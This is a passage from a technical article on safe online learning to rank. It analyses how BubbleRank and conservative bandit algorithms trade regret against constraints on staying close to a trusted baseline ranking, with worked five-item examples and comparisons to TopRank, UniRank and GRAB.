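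Users might well prefer the list that fails, (1,5,4,3,2), to the list that passes, (5,1,2,3,4). Everyone looks at the first position, where 90% of users click on the failing list and only 10% on the passing list. If clicks on different items are independent, 11% of users click nothing on the passing list, compared with 5% on the failing list and 3% on the base list.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of ranking quality, also gives the failing list a higher score. It adds up the items' attraction probabilities, with less weight on lower positions, and divides the sum by the best list's score. The failing list, (1,5,4,3,2), scores 0.91, and (5,1,2,3,4) scores 0.77. The two lists get equal clicks but different scores because NDCG's weights fall most steeply just after the first position, while the example's examination probabilities fall evenly.

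The violation count also has these problems, and it records only whether each list broke the rule, not how many clicks it lost. Suppose one learner shows (5,1,2,3,4) to 1,000 users. It has no violations but loses 400 clicks compared with the best list. Another learner shows 100 users (1,4,5,3,2), which has five misordered pairs and earns 1.54 clicks per user. It has 100 violations but loses only 36 clicks.

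The count can be even less informative when items have similar attraction probabilities. If items 2 to 5 had probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, the list (1,5,4,3,2) would still have six misordered pairs, but it would lose only 0.02 clicks instead of 0.40. A violation count therefore does not measure the size of the harm or the number of lost clicks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither regret nor the violation count directly measures list quality, and they also report NDCG.

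A live site could only estimate V(n), because counting misordered pairs requires knowing which items are really more attractive, which is what the algorithm is meant to learn. Li and colleagues can compute V(n) because they simulate the users.

### Why regret and violations belong together

A learner that always shows the base list has no violations under any of the four rules. But it never learns, so its regret grows linearly, as Li and colleagues found when they simulated this policy.

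Low regret can be just as misleading. When Katariya and colleagues tested an unconstrained learner on film recommendations in 2018, it had the lowest regret of the algorithms they compared, but it broke the item-matching rule more than 16,000 times in one task and more than 158,000 times in another. In the second task, this was about one recommendation in three. Someone who saw only the regret curves would choose this learner. Violation counts alone are not enough either, because they give no reason to prefer a safe learner to the fixed baseline.

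More recent work also reports the size of violations. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows users two items and observes which one they prefer. It reports regret, a safety ratio (the learner's total score so far divided by the baseline's), and the largest shortfall below the permitted ratio. In one experiment, the ratio had to stay above 0.95. An unconstrained learner's ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below the limit for roughly 100 rounds, while the ratio for the paper's constrained learner never fell below 0.991. Always choosing the baseline was also safe, but it had 3.5 times the constrained learner's regret.

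A violation count would have recorded the 100 bad rounds but not how far the ratio fell. Deb and colleagues average the safety ratio over 50 runs before measuring the shortfall, which can hide a breach in a single run. A full report would give the regret, the number of violations and their size, and would include the worst run.

### What "with high probability" means

A learner judges items by random clicks, so it can make mistakes. A series of unlucky clicks may make a poor item look good, and the learner then moves it up. Certainty is possible under a cumulative rule, as Wu and colleagues note: the learner can show the base list until it has saved enough budget to cover any later loss. With a 10% tolerance, however, this takes 90% of the run if later lists might earn nothing. Most guarantees therefore only limit the chance that the learner breaks the rule. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023),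 in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, write such a guarantee for learners that act in episodes, such as a robot that practises walking:

P(expected reward is at least γ in every episode) ≥ 1 − δ

Here γ is a floor below the baseline's reward, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Because "in every episode" is inside the probability, δ applies to the whole run. With δ at 1%, at least 99 runs in 100 should contain no unsafe list. If the 1% chance applied to each step separately, a site should expect 10,000 unsafe lists in a million steps.

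Wu and colleagues get this kind of guarantee from confidence intervals. They choose the intervals so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true values at all times. The learner calculates its budget from the lower ends of the intervals, so it never overestimates the budget as long as the intervals contain the true values.

BubbleRank stays within the pair-count limit throughout a run of n steps with probability at least 1 − K²/n, if the site sets the algorithm's confidence parameter to n⁻⁴. With five items and a million steps, the chance of any violation is at most 25 in a million. With ten items and 100 steps, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The corresponding bound for Katariya and colleagues' algorithm is 1 − 2L/(Kn), where L is the number of available items. With 200 films, ten positions and 100,000 steps, the chance of any violation is at most 0.04%.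 Neither bound limits how bad the lists can get in a run with a violation.

A weaker guarantee holds only in expectation. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) includes a relaxed setting in which the learner picks its action at random and only the average over its possible choices must meet the constraint. In the ranking example, a learner could show the base list with probability 3/4 and the reverse of the best order with probability 1/4. The average is 1.64 clicks, just above the 10% floor of 1.638, although a quarter of users get the worst possible list. Katariya and colleagues point out that ordinary A/B tests, which send a small share of traffic to a new system, are safe only in this sense.

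All of these guarantees concern expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the cumulative rule to the rewards the learner actually receives. These are closer to what a company sees in its accounts, but a rule based on them would not work for single lists, since some users click nothing even on a good list.

### Are cumulative rules too lax?

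Katariya and colleagues object that a cumulative rule lets the learner take a terrible action roughly once every 1/ε steps. Each baseline step adds a fraction ε of the baseline's reward to the allowed shortfall, and an action that earns nothing uses up a fraction 1 − ε. With a 10% tolerance, one visitor in ten could get a page of films that nobody wants. Li and colleagues similarly call cumulative safety "less stringent" than their per-step rule.

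The objection is strongest where a single bad step does lasting damage. Moradipari and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial, in which a treatment should not harm any patient, however well earlier patients did. Li, Huang and colleagues mention a robot that could damage itself on one walk, which a budget saved on earlier walks would not prevent.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, argue by contrast that even the cumulative rule is "often too strict in practice", because it has to hold after every step. A manager is more likely to check results every few days, so they propose checking only at fixed points, which gives the learner time to recover from early losses. In the example, if the site checked a 10% cumulative rule only after every 1,000 users, the learner could show the reverse of the best order to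 the first 252 users and then make up for the loss with the base list.

One side is protecting the company and the other is protecting individual users. A company's revenue adds up across users, so a good day can make up for a bad one, but a user who gets a useless list gains nothing from the better lists that other people see. If the aim is to protect users, the critics have the better argument, and checkpoints make the problem worse.

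Still, the pair-count rule is looser than the cumulative rule in some respects. It would let a learner show (5,1,2,3,4) to every user, at a permanent loss of 18% compared with the base list. A 10% cumulative rule would forbid that list on the first step, and would later allow it for at most 57% of users if the others saw the base list. A learner can satisfy either rule while breaking the other, because the pair-count rule limits how disordered each list may be and the cumulative rule limits how many clicks the site may lose in total. Of the four rules, only the per-round reward rule limits the expected loss on each list. Deb and colleagues use a cumulative rule, and they list as an open problem a version that every displayed pair must satisfy.

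## How does BubbleRank learn while staying close to a trusted list?

The pair-count rule's allowance of K/2 comes from the design of BubbleRank, an algorithm by Li and colleagues. BubbleRank starts with the production ranker's list as its base list and swaps neighbouring items at random to compare them. When clicks clearly favour the lower of two neighbours, it swaps them permanently in the base list. The name comes from bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. BubbleRank reorders only the items in its initial list, but *Exploration of Unranked Items in Safe Online Learning to Re-Rank* extends it to new ones.

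### One step of the algorithm

For every pair of items, BubbleRank keeps the number of informative clicks so far, N, and the lead of one item over the other in those clicks, S. Both start at zero. A pair is resolved once one item's lead passes the confidence threshold:

S > 2√(N · log(1/δ))

As in TopRank, δ controls the risk of a wrong decision. Each step then goes as follows:

1. BubbleRank divides the base list into pairs of neighbours. It alternates between two pairings: positions (1,2), (3,4) and so on in one step, and positions (2,3), (4,5) and so on in the next.
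2. It flips a fair coin for each unresolved pair in the current pairing and swaps the two items if the coin lands heads. Resolved pairs keep their order.
3. It shows the resulting list to the user and observes the clicks.
4. For each pair that had a coin flip, it checks whether the user clicked exactly one of the two items. If so, N rises by one and the clicked item gains a point on the other.
5. It goes through the base list from the top. Wherever an item's lead over the item directly above it exceeds the threshold, it swaps the two permanently.

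If the upper item's lead passes the threshold instead, BubbleRank leaves the base list unchanged and stops flipping a coin for that pair. Two items can also stop being neighbours before the clicks show which should rank higher. BubbleRank keeps their counts in case they become neighbours again.

The fourth step needs care in implementation because the published pseudocode differs from the written description and the regret proof. The pseudocode updates the counts of every pair in the current pairing, including resolved ones, while the description and proof assume updates only for pairs ordered by a coin flip. Without a coin flip, the upper item collects extra clicks just for being on top, and these clicks could reinforce a wrong decision.

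Li and colleagues set δ to n⁻⁴ for a run of n steps, which makes the threshold 4√(N · log n). In a run of a million steps, an item that won every informative click against its neighbour would pass the threshold after 222 such clicks, compared with 34 under TopRank.

### Why a coin flip makes the comparison fair

Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, introduced random swaps of neighbouring results to remove position bias from search data. On their search engine for the arXiv, an online archive of academic articles, users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the result ranked fiftieth more often than that when it appeared in first or second place.

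FairPairs picks one of the two pairings at random and swaps the items in each pair with probability one half. It counts only clicks on the lower item of a pair, because eye-tracking studies had found that users often don't look at the result just below one they click. FairPairs collects training data for a separate ranking method and never changes the base list. BubbleRank adds the confidence threshold, the permanent swaps and the rule for when to stop experimenting, and it counts clicks in both positions.

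The coin puts each item on top half the time, so neither benefits more from its position. For example, items 3 and 2 are in the wrong order in the base list (1,3,2,5,4). If clicks on different items are independent, 25% of users shown that order click item 2 but not item 3, and 23% do the opposite, even though item 2 is much more attractive. In the swapped order, the figures are 39% and 13%. The averages over both orders are 32% and 18%, so item 2 gains about 28 points for every 100 informative clicks. The guaranteed minimum is 17, the same as TopRank's.

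The other coin flips in the same list do not affect this comparison. Li and colleagues assume that the chance of a user examining a position depends on which items are above it, but not on their order. The pairs never overlap, so every other pair lies entirely above or entirely below the two items being compared, and swapping that pair doesn't change which items are above these two. One user can therefore contribute to as many as K/2 comparisons.

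Li and colleagues also make the less secure assumption that a weaker item never makes users less likely to examine the position below it. This holds in the cascade model, for example, where users who find nothing attractive keep reading. But Radlinski and Joachims tested real users by randomly swapping the fiftieth result with one of the top eight, over about three months and 44,399 queries. Users were slightly less likely to click a result when the one just above it had been moved up from fiftieth place, perhaps because an irrelevant result made them give up.

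This effect was much smaller than that of a result's own relevance, and it faded quickly further down the list. When a pair contained the fiftieth result and one of the original top five, users still clicked the top-five result in the lower position significantly more often than the fiftieth result in that position, as expected. So with users like these, the coin flip probably still favours the better item, but the guaranteed minimum no longer strictly applies. Neighbour swaps have remained in practical use, including in Thumbtack's position-bias experiment, published in 2022.

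### The five-item example

Suppose BubbleRank starts from (1,3,2,5,4) and runs for a million steps. One pairing compares item 1 with item 3 and item 2 with item 5. Both pairs are already in the right order, so swapping them can only reduce expected clicks. The four possible lists get 1.82, 1.74, 1.70 and 1.62 expected clicks.

The other pairing compares item 3 with item 2 and item 5 with item 4. Both pairs are in the wrong order, so swapping either one adds clicks, and the four lists yield 1.82, 1.86, 1.86 and 1.90 clicks. A quarter of the users in these steps see the best order from the beginning, long before BubbleRank has enough evidence to adopt it. The average over both pairings is 1.79 clicks, compared with 1.82 for the base list and 1.50 for TopRank's first shuffles.

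The table shows when the changes would come if every lead grew at its expected rate.

| From about step | Base list | Unresolved neighbours | Average expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,3,2,5,4) | 1 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 5, 5 and 4 | 1.79 |
| 1,800 | (1,3,2,5,4) | 3 and 2, 5 and 4 | 1.84 |
| 11,400 | (1,2,3,5,4) | 1 and 2, 3 and 5, 5 and 4 | 1.84 |
| 14,100 | (1,2,3,4,5) | 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1.88 |
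| 17,300 | (1,2,3,4,5) | 3 and 4 | 1.89 |
| 28,600 | (1,2,3,4,5) | none | 1.90 |

BubbleRank can reach the best order with two permanent swaps. On average, the displayed list becomes better than the initial base list well before the first swap, because BubbleRank soon stops the two harmful experiments and continues the two helpful ones.

Unlike the middle positions, the last two are slow because few users look that far down. Only 12% of the coin flips for items 4 and 5 lead to an informative click, compared with 50% for items 2 and 3. Item 4 is three times as attractive as item 5, so BubbleRank needs only about 815 informative clicks to order them, compared with about 2,900 for items 2 and 3, but it still takes longer to collect them.

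BubbleRank has the best base list after about 14,100 steps, but it keeps experimenting for roughly another 14,000 because it hasn't yet compared item 3 with item 4 and has no data showing that their order is right. Over the whole run, it loses about 1,100 clicks compared with always showing the best order, while keeping the initial list would lose 80,000.

BubbleRank compares seven of the ten possible pairs. It starts with the four pairs of neighbours in the base list. Swapping items 3 and 2 creates two new pairs of neighbours, 1 and 2, and 3 and 5. Swapping items 5 and 4 creates only one, 3 and 4, because they are at the end of the list. BubbleRank never compares item 1 with item 4 or 5, or item 2 with item 4. The total would still be seven if the swaps happened in the opposite order.

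In general, a permanent swap creates at most two new pairs of neighbours. If no confidence bound fails, BubbleRank makes at most one permanent swap for each misordered pair in the initial list. The number of pairs it ever compares is then at most

K − 1 + 2M(R₀)

where M(R₀) is the number of misordered pairs at the start. In the example the limit is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. The same expression appears in BubbleRank's regret bound, so a better initial list lowers the bound.

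### Why the displayed lists stay within the limit

The safety proof treats temporary and permanent swaps separately. Because a temporary swap exchanges two neighbours, it changes the order of only that pair. BubbleRank makes at most K/2 temporary swaps in a step, so a displayed list can have at most K/2 more misordered pairs than the current base list.

BubbleRank makes a permanent swap only when the lower item's lead exceeds the threshold. If that item is more attractive, the swap removes exactly one misordered pair from the base list. The number of misordered pairs can rise only if a less attractive item's lead over a more attractive one exceeds the threshold. As long as this never happens, no base list has more misordered pairs than the initial one, and no displayed list has more than M(R₀) + K/2.

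What remains is the chance of such an error. The lead of a less attractive item goes up or down by one with each informative click, and on average it falls. Li and colleagues use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a running total like this can stray from its expected path. For one pair at one moment, the chance of an error is at most √δ. Adding up these chances over all pairs and steps gives at most K²n√δ, which includes some errors that matter only for the regret bound. With δ = n⁻⁴ this becomes K²/n, so the guarantee is

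P(M(Rₜ) ≤ M(R₀) + K/2 for every t from 1 to n) ≥ 1 − K²/n

For ten items and 5 million steps, the chance of any violation is at most 1 in 50,000.

With ten items and a horizon of 100 steps, BubbleRank never breaks the safety rule, even though the formula guarantees nothing. An item needs at least 74 informative clicks to pass the threshold, but no pair can get more than 50, because each pairing comes up only every second step. The base list therefore can't change, and temporary swaps alone can't break the rule. The same is true of any horizon shorter than about 160 steps, so a site gets no lasting improvement from such a short run.

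The first version of the paper, which Li and colleagues released in June 2018, describes the same algorithm but has no limit on misordered pairs. It states instead that, with the same probability, no base list earns fewer expected clicks than the one before it. The limit, added later, covers the displayed lists, which users see and which can be worse than the base list.

### When the horizon is unknown

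Both the threshold and the guarantee depend on n, the number of times people will search for a given query, which a site rarely knows in advance. Li and colleagues suggest the doubling trick, in which the site starts with a guess for n. If the number of searches exceeds the guess, BubbleRank doubles it, returns to the initial base list and keeps its existing click counts.

Going back to the initial list delays learning only briefly. If the first guess in the example was a million steps, doubling it raises the threshold by about 2.5%, so each comparison needs about 5% more informative clicks. BubbleRank would make both permanent swaps again within about 700 steps, compared with 14,100 the first time.

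Keeping the counts matters because the standard doubling trick restarts the learner from nothing each time. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the trick to work from 1995. They prove that a learner whose regret grows like log n when it knows the horizon has regret of at least order (log n)² with the trick. The number of restarts grows like log n, and the learner adds regret by relearning after each one. Horizons that grow much faster, for instance by squaring each time, avoid the problem. BubbleRank's version should avoid most of the added regret because it keeps all its click data, although Li and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for it.

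The safety guarantee also holds with doubling, but its strength depends heavily on the first guess. The chance of failure halves with each phase, so the total stays below 2K²/n₀, where K is the number of items and n₀ is the first guess. For ten items, that limit is 20% if the site starts with 1,000 steps and 0.02% if it starts with a million. Guessing high doesn't slow learning much, since planning for a billion steps instead of a million requires only 50% more informative clicks per comparison.

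### Closer to the base list than the rule requires

No item takes part in two coin flips in the same step, so every item appears at most one place from its position in the current base list. The doctoral thesis *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (Li, 2021) attributes the algorithm's safety to these swaps between neighbours. The pair-count rule is much looser than BubbleRank. It allows 49 of the 120 orders in the five-item example, while BubbleRank can show only seven of them at first and 13 over the whole run shown in the table.

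One of the excluded orders is (5,1,2,3,4), which passes the pair-count rule even though the worst item is on top. Item 5 is fourth in the base list, so BubbleRank can't show it higher than third. At first, only item 1 or item 3 can appear in the top position. After the first permanent swap in the table, only item 1 or item 2 can.

The worst list BubbleRank can display also improves as it learns. The rule allows up to four misordered pairs throughout the run, but once the base list is in the best order, no displayed list can have more than two. An item can still move from the bottom of the list to the top over a long run, but it has to beat each item it passes.

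Staying close to the base list does not guarantee a minimum number of clicks. At the start of the example, one user in eight sees (3,1,5,2,4), which earns 1.62 expected clicks. That is 11% fewer than the base list earns, so BubbleRank would break the per-round reward rule with a 10% tolerance.

The protection also depends on the base list having no very poor item near the top. If BubbleRank started from (1,5,2,3,4), one user in four would see item 5 in first place until BubbleRank had enough clicks to tell which of items 1 and 5 is better. At the expected rate this would take about 640 steps, so about 160 users would see the worst item on top. Some of them would get the list (5,1,2,3,4).

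## Why does learning by neighbour swaps take longer?

BubbleRank moves items only one place at a time because of the swap rule that keeps its lists safe. It also requires strong evidence before making each move permanent. The amount of evidence depends mostly on the constants in its confidence threshold, which could be smaller without weakening the safety guarantee. The regret bound that Li and colleagues prove for BubbleRank combines both effects, so separating them takes some work.

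### The regret bound

For any click model that meets their assumptions, and items that all differ in attraction, the bound is

regret after n steps ≤ 180K · (χmax/χmin) · (K − 1 + 2M(R₀)) · log(1/δ) / gap_min + √δ · K³n²

Here K is the number of items and M(R₀) is the number of misordered pairs in the initial base list. χmax and χmin are the probabilities that users examine the first and last positions when they see the best list. gap_min is the smallest gap between two neighbours in the best order, and δ is the confidence parameter. With δ = n⁻⁴, log(1/δ) equals 4 log n, and the last term shrinks to K³, which is 125 clicks for five items.

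In the five-item example, the examination ratio is 5, the pair count is 8 and the smallest gap is 0.2. Over a million steps, these values give a bound of about 9.9 million lost clicks, although users could make at most 5 million clicks in that time. The run traced in the previous section loses only about 1,100. The bound is therefore too loose to predict the loss, but its formula shows which quantities matter. TopRank's bound doesn't depend on the examination ratio or the quality of a starting list.

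The proof limits how many clicks an unresolved pair can cost before BubbleRank settles it:

1. With probability at least 1 − √δ · K²n, every lead stays close enough to its expected path that BubbleRank makes no wrong decisions. Otherwise it could lose up to K clicks at every step, which gives the last term of the bound.
2. If there are no wrong decisions, a less attractive item can appear directly above a more attractive one only because of unresolved pairs. The loss in one step is at most 3K · χmax times the sum of the gaps in these pairs. The factor K allows for a loss at every position. The factor 3 is needed because coin flips can bring together two items from different pairs.
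3. Each coin flip also raises the better item's lead over the other, on average by at least χmin times the gap. Each pair has a coin flip only every second step, so the total loss is at most 6K · χmax/χmin times the total rise in the leads.
4. Once a lead passes the threshold, the coin flips for that pair stop. No lead therefore exceeds 30 · log(1/δ)/gap_min.
5. BubbleRank compares at most K − 1 + 2M(R₀) pairs. Multiplying this by the limits in the previous two steps gives the main term.

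The second and third steps make the result so large. For an unresolved pair with a gap of 0.2, the proof allows a loss of 3 clicks per step, although swapping two neighbours in the example changes expected clicks by only 0.04. The proof also combines the loss from a mistake at the top of the list with the slow learning from a test at the bottom. In the cascade model, reordering the five items never changes expected clicks, so the true regret is zero, but the bound is about 190 million.

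### One comparison after another

Suppose only one of ten items answers a query, and the base list puts it last. Every user scrolls down and clicks only this item. In a run of a million steps, BubbleRank needs 222 informative clicks before the item can pass the one above it. BubbleRank flips a coin to order this pair only every second step, so this takes about 444 steps. The count then starts again from zero for the item and its next neighbour. After nine such comparisons, or about 4,000 steps, the item reaches the top.

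TopRank shuffles all ten items together, so each click counts against the other nine at once. It needs 34 clicks, so it takes 34 steps. BubbleRank takes about 118 times as long, even with users who are as attentive and consistent as possible. Making the comparisons in sequence accounts for a factor of 9, alternating between the two pairings for a factor of 2, and the stricter threshold for a factor of about 6.5.

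Real preferences are less clear, so most comparisons take longer. In the five-item example, suppose the base list were (2,3,4,5,1), with the best item at the bottom. The table shows how long item 1 would take to pass each of the others if every lead grew at its expected rate. The last column gives the times for BubbleRank's swaps with TopRank's confidence threshold.

| Item 1 against | Positions | Steps with BubbleRank's threshold | Steps with TopRank's threshold |
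|---|---|---|---|
| Item 5 | 4 and 5 | 2,200 | 340 |
| Item 4 | 3 and 4 | 2,300 | 360 |
| Item 3 | 2 and 3 | 3,100 | 490 |
| Item 2 | 1 and 2 | 5,900 | 940 |
| Total | | 13,500 | 2,100 |

TopRank would have item 1 alone at the top after about 600 steps. It starts the hardest comparison, between items 1 and 2, at the first step and finishes soon after that comparison ends. BubbleRank cannot start it until item 1 has passed the other three items. BubbleRank takes about 22 times as long in total. The threshold accounts for a factor of 6.3 and the swap rule for a factor of 3.5, more than half of which is due to the alternating pairings.

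In this case the slow start doesn't even protect users. The base list (2,3,4,5,1) earns 1.50 expected clicks, the same as a random order, so TopRank's first shuffles would be no worse on average. This isn't apparent from the number of misordered pairs, which is only four out of a possible ten.

The number of misordered pairs is also a poor guide to the delay. The list (2,1,4,3,6,5,8,7,10,9) has five misordered pairs, but they do not overlap, so BubbleRank can work on all five in parallel. A list with a single item five places too low also has five misordered pairs, but BubbleRank has to resolve them one by one.

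### Testing where few users look

BubbleRank tests each item next to its current position, so when a good item is near the bottom, BubbleRank tests it where few users will see it. For example, BubbleRank needs about 640 steps to tell items 1 and 5 apart in the first two positions, but about 2,200 in the last two. The threshold is the same in both cases, but fewer coin flips lead to an informative click in the last two positions.

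Li and colleagues regard this limitation as intrinsic to BubbleRank, because an attractive item cannot rise until users have clicked it often enough in a position they may rarely examine. They tested the effect in simulations for the 2019 published version of their paper. One of ten items, which started in last place, had an attraction probability of 0.9, and the other nine had 0.5. Users examined the first eight positions with probability 0.9 and the last two with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32. Over a million steps, BubbleRank's regret roughly doubled each time the examination probability of the last two positions halved. Li's 2021 thesis repeats this result.

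The expected click rates explain the trend. With δ = n⁻⁴, the best item would need about 5,250 steps to pass its first neighbour if users examined the last two positions with probability 1/2, and about 121,000 if they did so with probability 1/32. The remaining eight comparisons would take less than 21,000 steps in total, because nearly all of them involve positions that most users examine. TopRank would need only about 180 steps at probability 1/2 and 230 at 1/32 to separate the best item from the other nine, because its shuffles put the item in one of the first eight positions 80% of the time.

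This test supports the mechanism behind the factor 1/χmin but does not confirm the bound itself. Nine of the items are equally attractive, so the smallest gap is zero and the formula gives no finite limit.

That mechanism does the most harm when a very good item is stuck at the bottom. If two items both belong near the bottom, testing them is slow but loses few clicks. In the earlier run from (1,3,2,5,4), BubbleRank took about 14,100 steps to put items 4 and 5 in the right order, but the wrong order lost only 0.04 clicks per step. The bound does not distinguish between these two cases.

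In the cascade model, the delay is shorter than χmin implies, because χmin refers to the best list and more users reach the bottom of a poor one. About 9% of users would reach item 1 in the list (2,3,4,5,1), whereas χmin is only about 1%.

Testing at the top instead is not always better. Gauthier and colleagues point out in their work on UniRank that it needs fewer tests in the position-based model but loses more clicks in each one. The best compromise depends on the attraction and examination probabilities, which the learner does not know at the start.

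### A stricter threshold than the guarantee needs

BubbleRank's threshold is responsible for the largest single factor in the five-item table. Let g be the average amount by which the better item's lead grows per informative click. After N such clicks, the expected lead is gN. Setting this equal to each algorithm's threshold gives the number of clicks that a comparison needs:

BubbleRank: N = 4 log(1/δ) / g²

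TopRank: N = 2 log(c√N/δ) / g²

Li and colleagues ran their main simulations for n = 5 million steps. At that length, with δ set according to each algorithm's theory (n⁻⁴ for BubbleRank and 1/n for TopRank), BubbleRank needs about 247/g² informative clicks and TopRank about 40/g². Items 2 and 3 in the middle of the example list have g = 0.28, so BubbleRank would need about 3,200 clicks and TopRank about 510.

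The additional clicks do not give a stronger guarantee. When every item is on the list, both proofs bound the chance of a wrong decision during the run by K²/n. Lattimore and colleagues get this bound from a single inequality that covers every step of the run. Li and colleagues bound the chance of error at each step separately and add these bounds over all n steps, so each one must be much smaller.

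The BubbleRank proof also uses a loose form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. One informative click moves a lead up or down by one, which is a range of two, but the proof allows for a range of four. This gives an error probability of √δ for each pair at each moment, whereas a range of two would give δ². Setting δ to 1/n would then be enough to keep the overall limit of K²/n, and BubbleRank would need about 62/g² clicks instead of 247/g². The lower figure is about 1.5 times TopRank's.

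A weaker guarantee would save fewer clicks. With TopRank's form of the threshold, five items and a million steps, the chance of any wrong decision is at most 25 in a million. Raising this to 1% would reduce the clicks needed to compare items 2 and 3 by only about a third, because the number of clicks depends on the logarithm of the error probability. A very small error probability therefore requires fairly few extra clicks, provided that the proof does not waste much of the evidence.

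It is unclear how much the threshold mattered in the published experiments. Lattimore and colleagues set δ to 1/n when they tested TopRank. Li and colleagues don't report the δ they used for either algorithm in their comparison, and neither does Li's thesis. Li and colleagues attribute BubbleRank's slower learning to its safety constraint. But if they used the values from the theory, each comparison in BubbleRank also needed about six times as many informative clicks as in TopRank because of the threshold, which is unrelated to swapping neighbours.

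### The number of comparisons is not the problem

The factor K − 1 + 2M(R₀) can exceed the number of pairs that exist, so a large value does not mean that BubbleRank makes more comparisons than TopRank. Ten items form only 45 pairs. The formula gives 45 when the initial list has 18 misordered pairs, and more when the list has more misordered pairs, reaching 99 for a list in reverse order. A tighter version of the bound would use the smaller of K − 1 + 2M(R₀) and K(K − 1)/2.

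With a good base list, BubbleRank makes fewer comparisons than TopRank may need. If the list of ten is already perfect, BubbleRank compares only the nine pairs of neighbours, while TopRank's bound allows for all 45 pairs. When M(R₀) is proportional to K and the examination ratio is fixed, both bounds are of order (K²/gap) · log n, and Li and colleagues call the two algorithms comparable in this case. The delay comes from how long the comparisons take and how many cannot start until others finish.

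A worse initial list still increases the loss. In the 2019 paper, Li and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten random base lists for each of 100 queries from the Yandex data. Regret rose linearly with the number of misordered pairs under the cascade model, the position-based model and the dependent click model, which extends the cascade model by allowing users to click several items.

This matches the shape of the bound but does not confirm its pair count. About three quarters of all orders of ten items have more than 18 misordered pairs, so for most random lists the formula gives more pairs than exist. A simpler reason to expect a rising trend is that BubbleRank has to swap every misordered pair once to sort the list, so it needs at least M(R₀) comparisons. Lists with more misordered pairs also tend to lose more clicks at each step while BubbleRank sorts them, and the test does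 not separate the two effects.

### Moving locally without being slow

UniRank also moves between similar rankings, yet its regret bound is better than TopRank's when the best items all differ in attraction. *Parametric Graph for Unimodal Ranking Bandit* (Gauthier, Gaudel and colleagues, 2021) presents a second algorithm, GRAB, which makes even smaller changes. GRAB records how often users click each item in each position. At every step, it uses these records to estimate which list would get the most clicks and makes that list the leader. It then displays either the leader or a list that differs from it by one change, which either swaps two items in positions with neighbouring click rates or replaces the item in the least clicked position with one from outside the list.

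Like UniRank's, GRAB's regret is of order (L/gap) · log n, where L is the number of available items and the gap is the smallest loss in expected clicks from one such change to the best list. In the example, the main term of its bound is about 11,000 clicks. This is more than TopRank's 4,400, partly because GRAB relies on differences in total clicks, and a swap of neighbours changes the total by only 0.04. In simulations from 2021 with Yandex data and 10 million steps, GRAB nevertheless had about half the regret of most other algorithms, including TopRank. In the UniRank experiments a year later, however, GRAB's regret was high on one Yandex query and on an artificial problem, even though the simulated users followed the position-based model that GRAB assumes.

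These results show that small changes to the displayed list do not by themselves make learning slow. But neither algorithm has a trusted list to protect. GRAB's leader can change to a completely different order in one step if the estimated click rates change. UniRank starts with a full shuffle, which often breaks the pair-count rule, and then acts on a lead of any size.

Algorithms without a safety constraint get much of their speed in long runs from being free to act on weak evidence. UniRank's leader is wrong for a number of steps that grows only like log log n, because the algorithm can adopt a better order as soon as that order has a slight lead. BubbleRank makes each permanent swap only after a number of informative clicks proportional to log n, so the time it needs to sort the initial list also grows like log n. The comparison is less informative about short runs, because the proof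 doesn't give the size of UniRank's log log n term.

A safe learner could perhaps use part of this approach by setting two thresholds. A moderate lead would be enough to swap two items in the base list, but only a large lead would end the tests between them. BubbleRank stops testing a pair once it swaps them permanently, so a wrong swap could reduce clicks for the rest of the run. If tests continued, the learner could correct it. The learner would still need enough evidence before each swap to keep violations rare, so it could not act on a single click as UniRank does.

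### Is the delay unavoidable?

An upper bound limits how much an algorithm can lose, and a simulation shows how much it lost in particular cases. Proving that safety must slow every learner would require a lower bound, a minimum loss for any learner that obeys the safety rule, which Li and colleagues do not provide. They conclude from the examination test that the dependence on 1/χmin is "generally unavoidable", but they ran that test only on BubbleRank.

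Lower bounds for learners without a safety rule do not settle the question either. The worst-case lower bound from Lattimore and colleagues assumes at least eight times as many items as positions. Its proof also uses a click model in which every displayed item gets the same attention, so the order of the list has no effect. The bound therefore does not cover reordering a fixed set of items. In the UniRank paper, Gauthier and colleagues mention two earlier lower bounds that depend on the gaps, but these count only the loss from rejecting items that do not belong on the list. They suggest a form for a more complete bound and leave the proof to others.

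The closest result comes from research on sorting that doesn't involve clicks. Gavenčiak, Geissmann and Lengler (2018), in *Sorting by Swaps with Noisy Comparisons*, studied a process that compares a random pair of items at each step, with a fixed chance of error, and immediately swaps them if they seem to be in the wrong order. When the process compares only neighbours, the number of steps before the list is about as well sorted as it will get grows in proportion to the square of the number of items. In their simulations with error rates up to 20%, the number of steps was between one and two times that square.

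When the process could compare any two items, it was faster by a factor almost as large as the number of items, but the final order was much worse. Errors between distant items kept undoing earlier progress, and the number of misordered pairs stayed within a constant factor of the number in a random order. When the process could compare only neighbours, the number of misordered pairs grew only in proportion to the number of items. Comparisons at intermediate distances gave results between these two.

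This supports the idea that neighbour swaps are slow, but the process differs from BubbleRank in two ways. It makes one comparison per step, while BubbleRank can make up to K/2. It also acts on every comparison, so errors that a confidence threshold would make rare affect its final order. The poor results for distant swaps therefore may not apply to a learner that waits for enough evidence before swapping.

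The pair-count rule does allow some swaps between items that aren't neighbours. With ten items, a displayed list may have five more misordered pairs than the initial list. Swapping two items three places apart changes the order of at most five pairs: the two swapped items, and each of them with the two items in between. A learner could test one such pair per list without breaking the rule. The comparison would still be fair, because TopRank's argument about mirror lists applies to any two positions. Permanently swapping a misordered pair also reduces the number of misordered pairs, however far apart the two items are.

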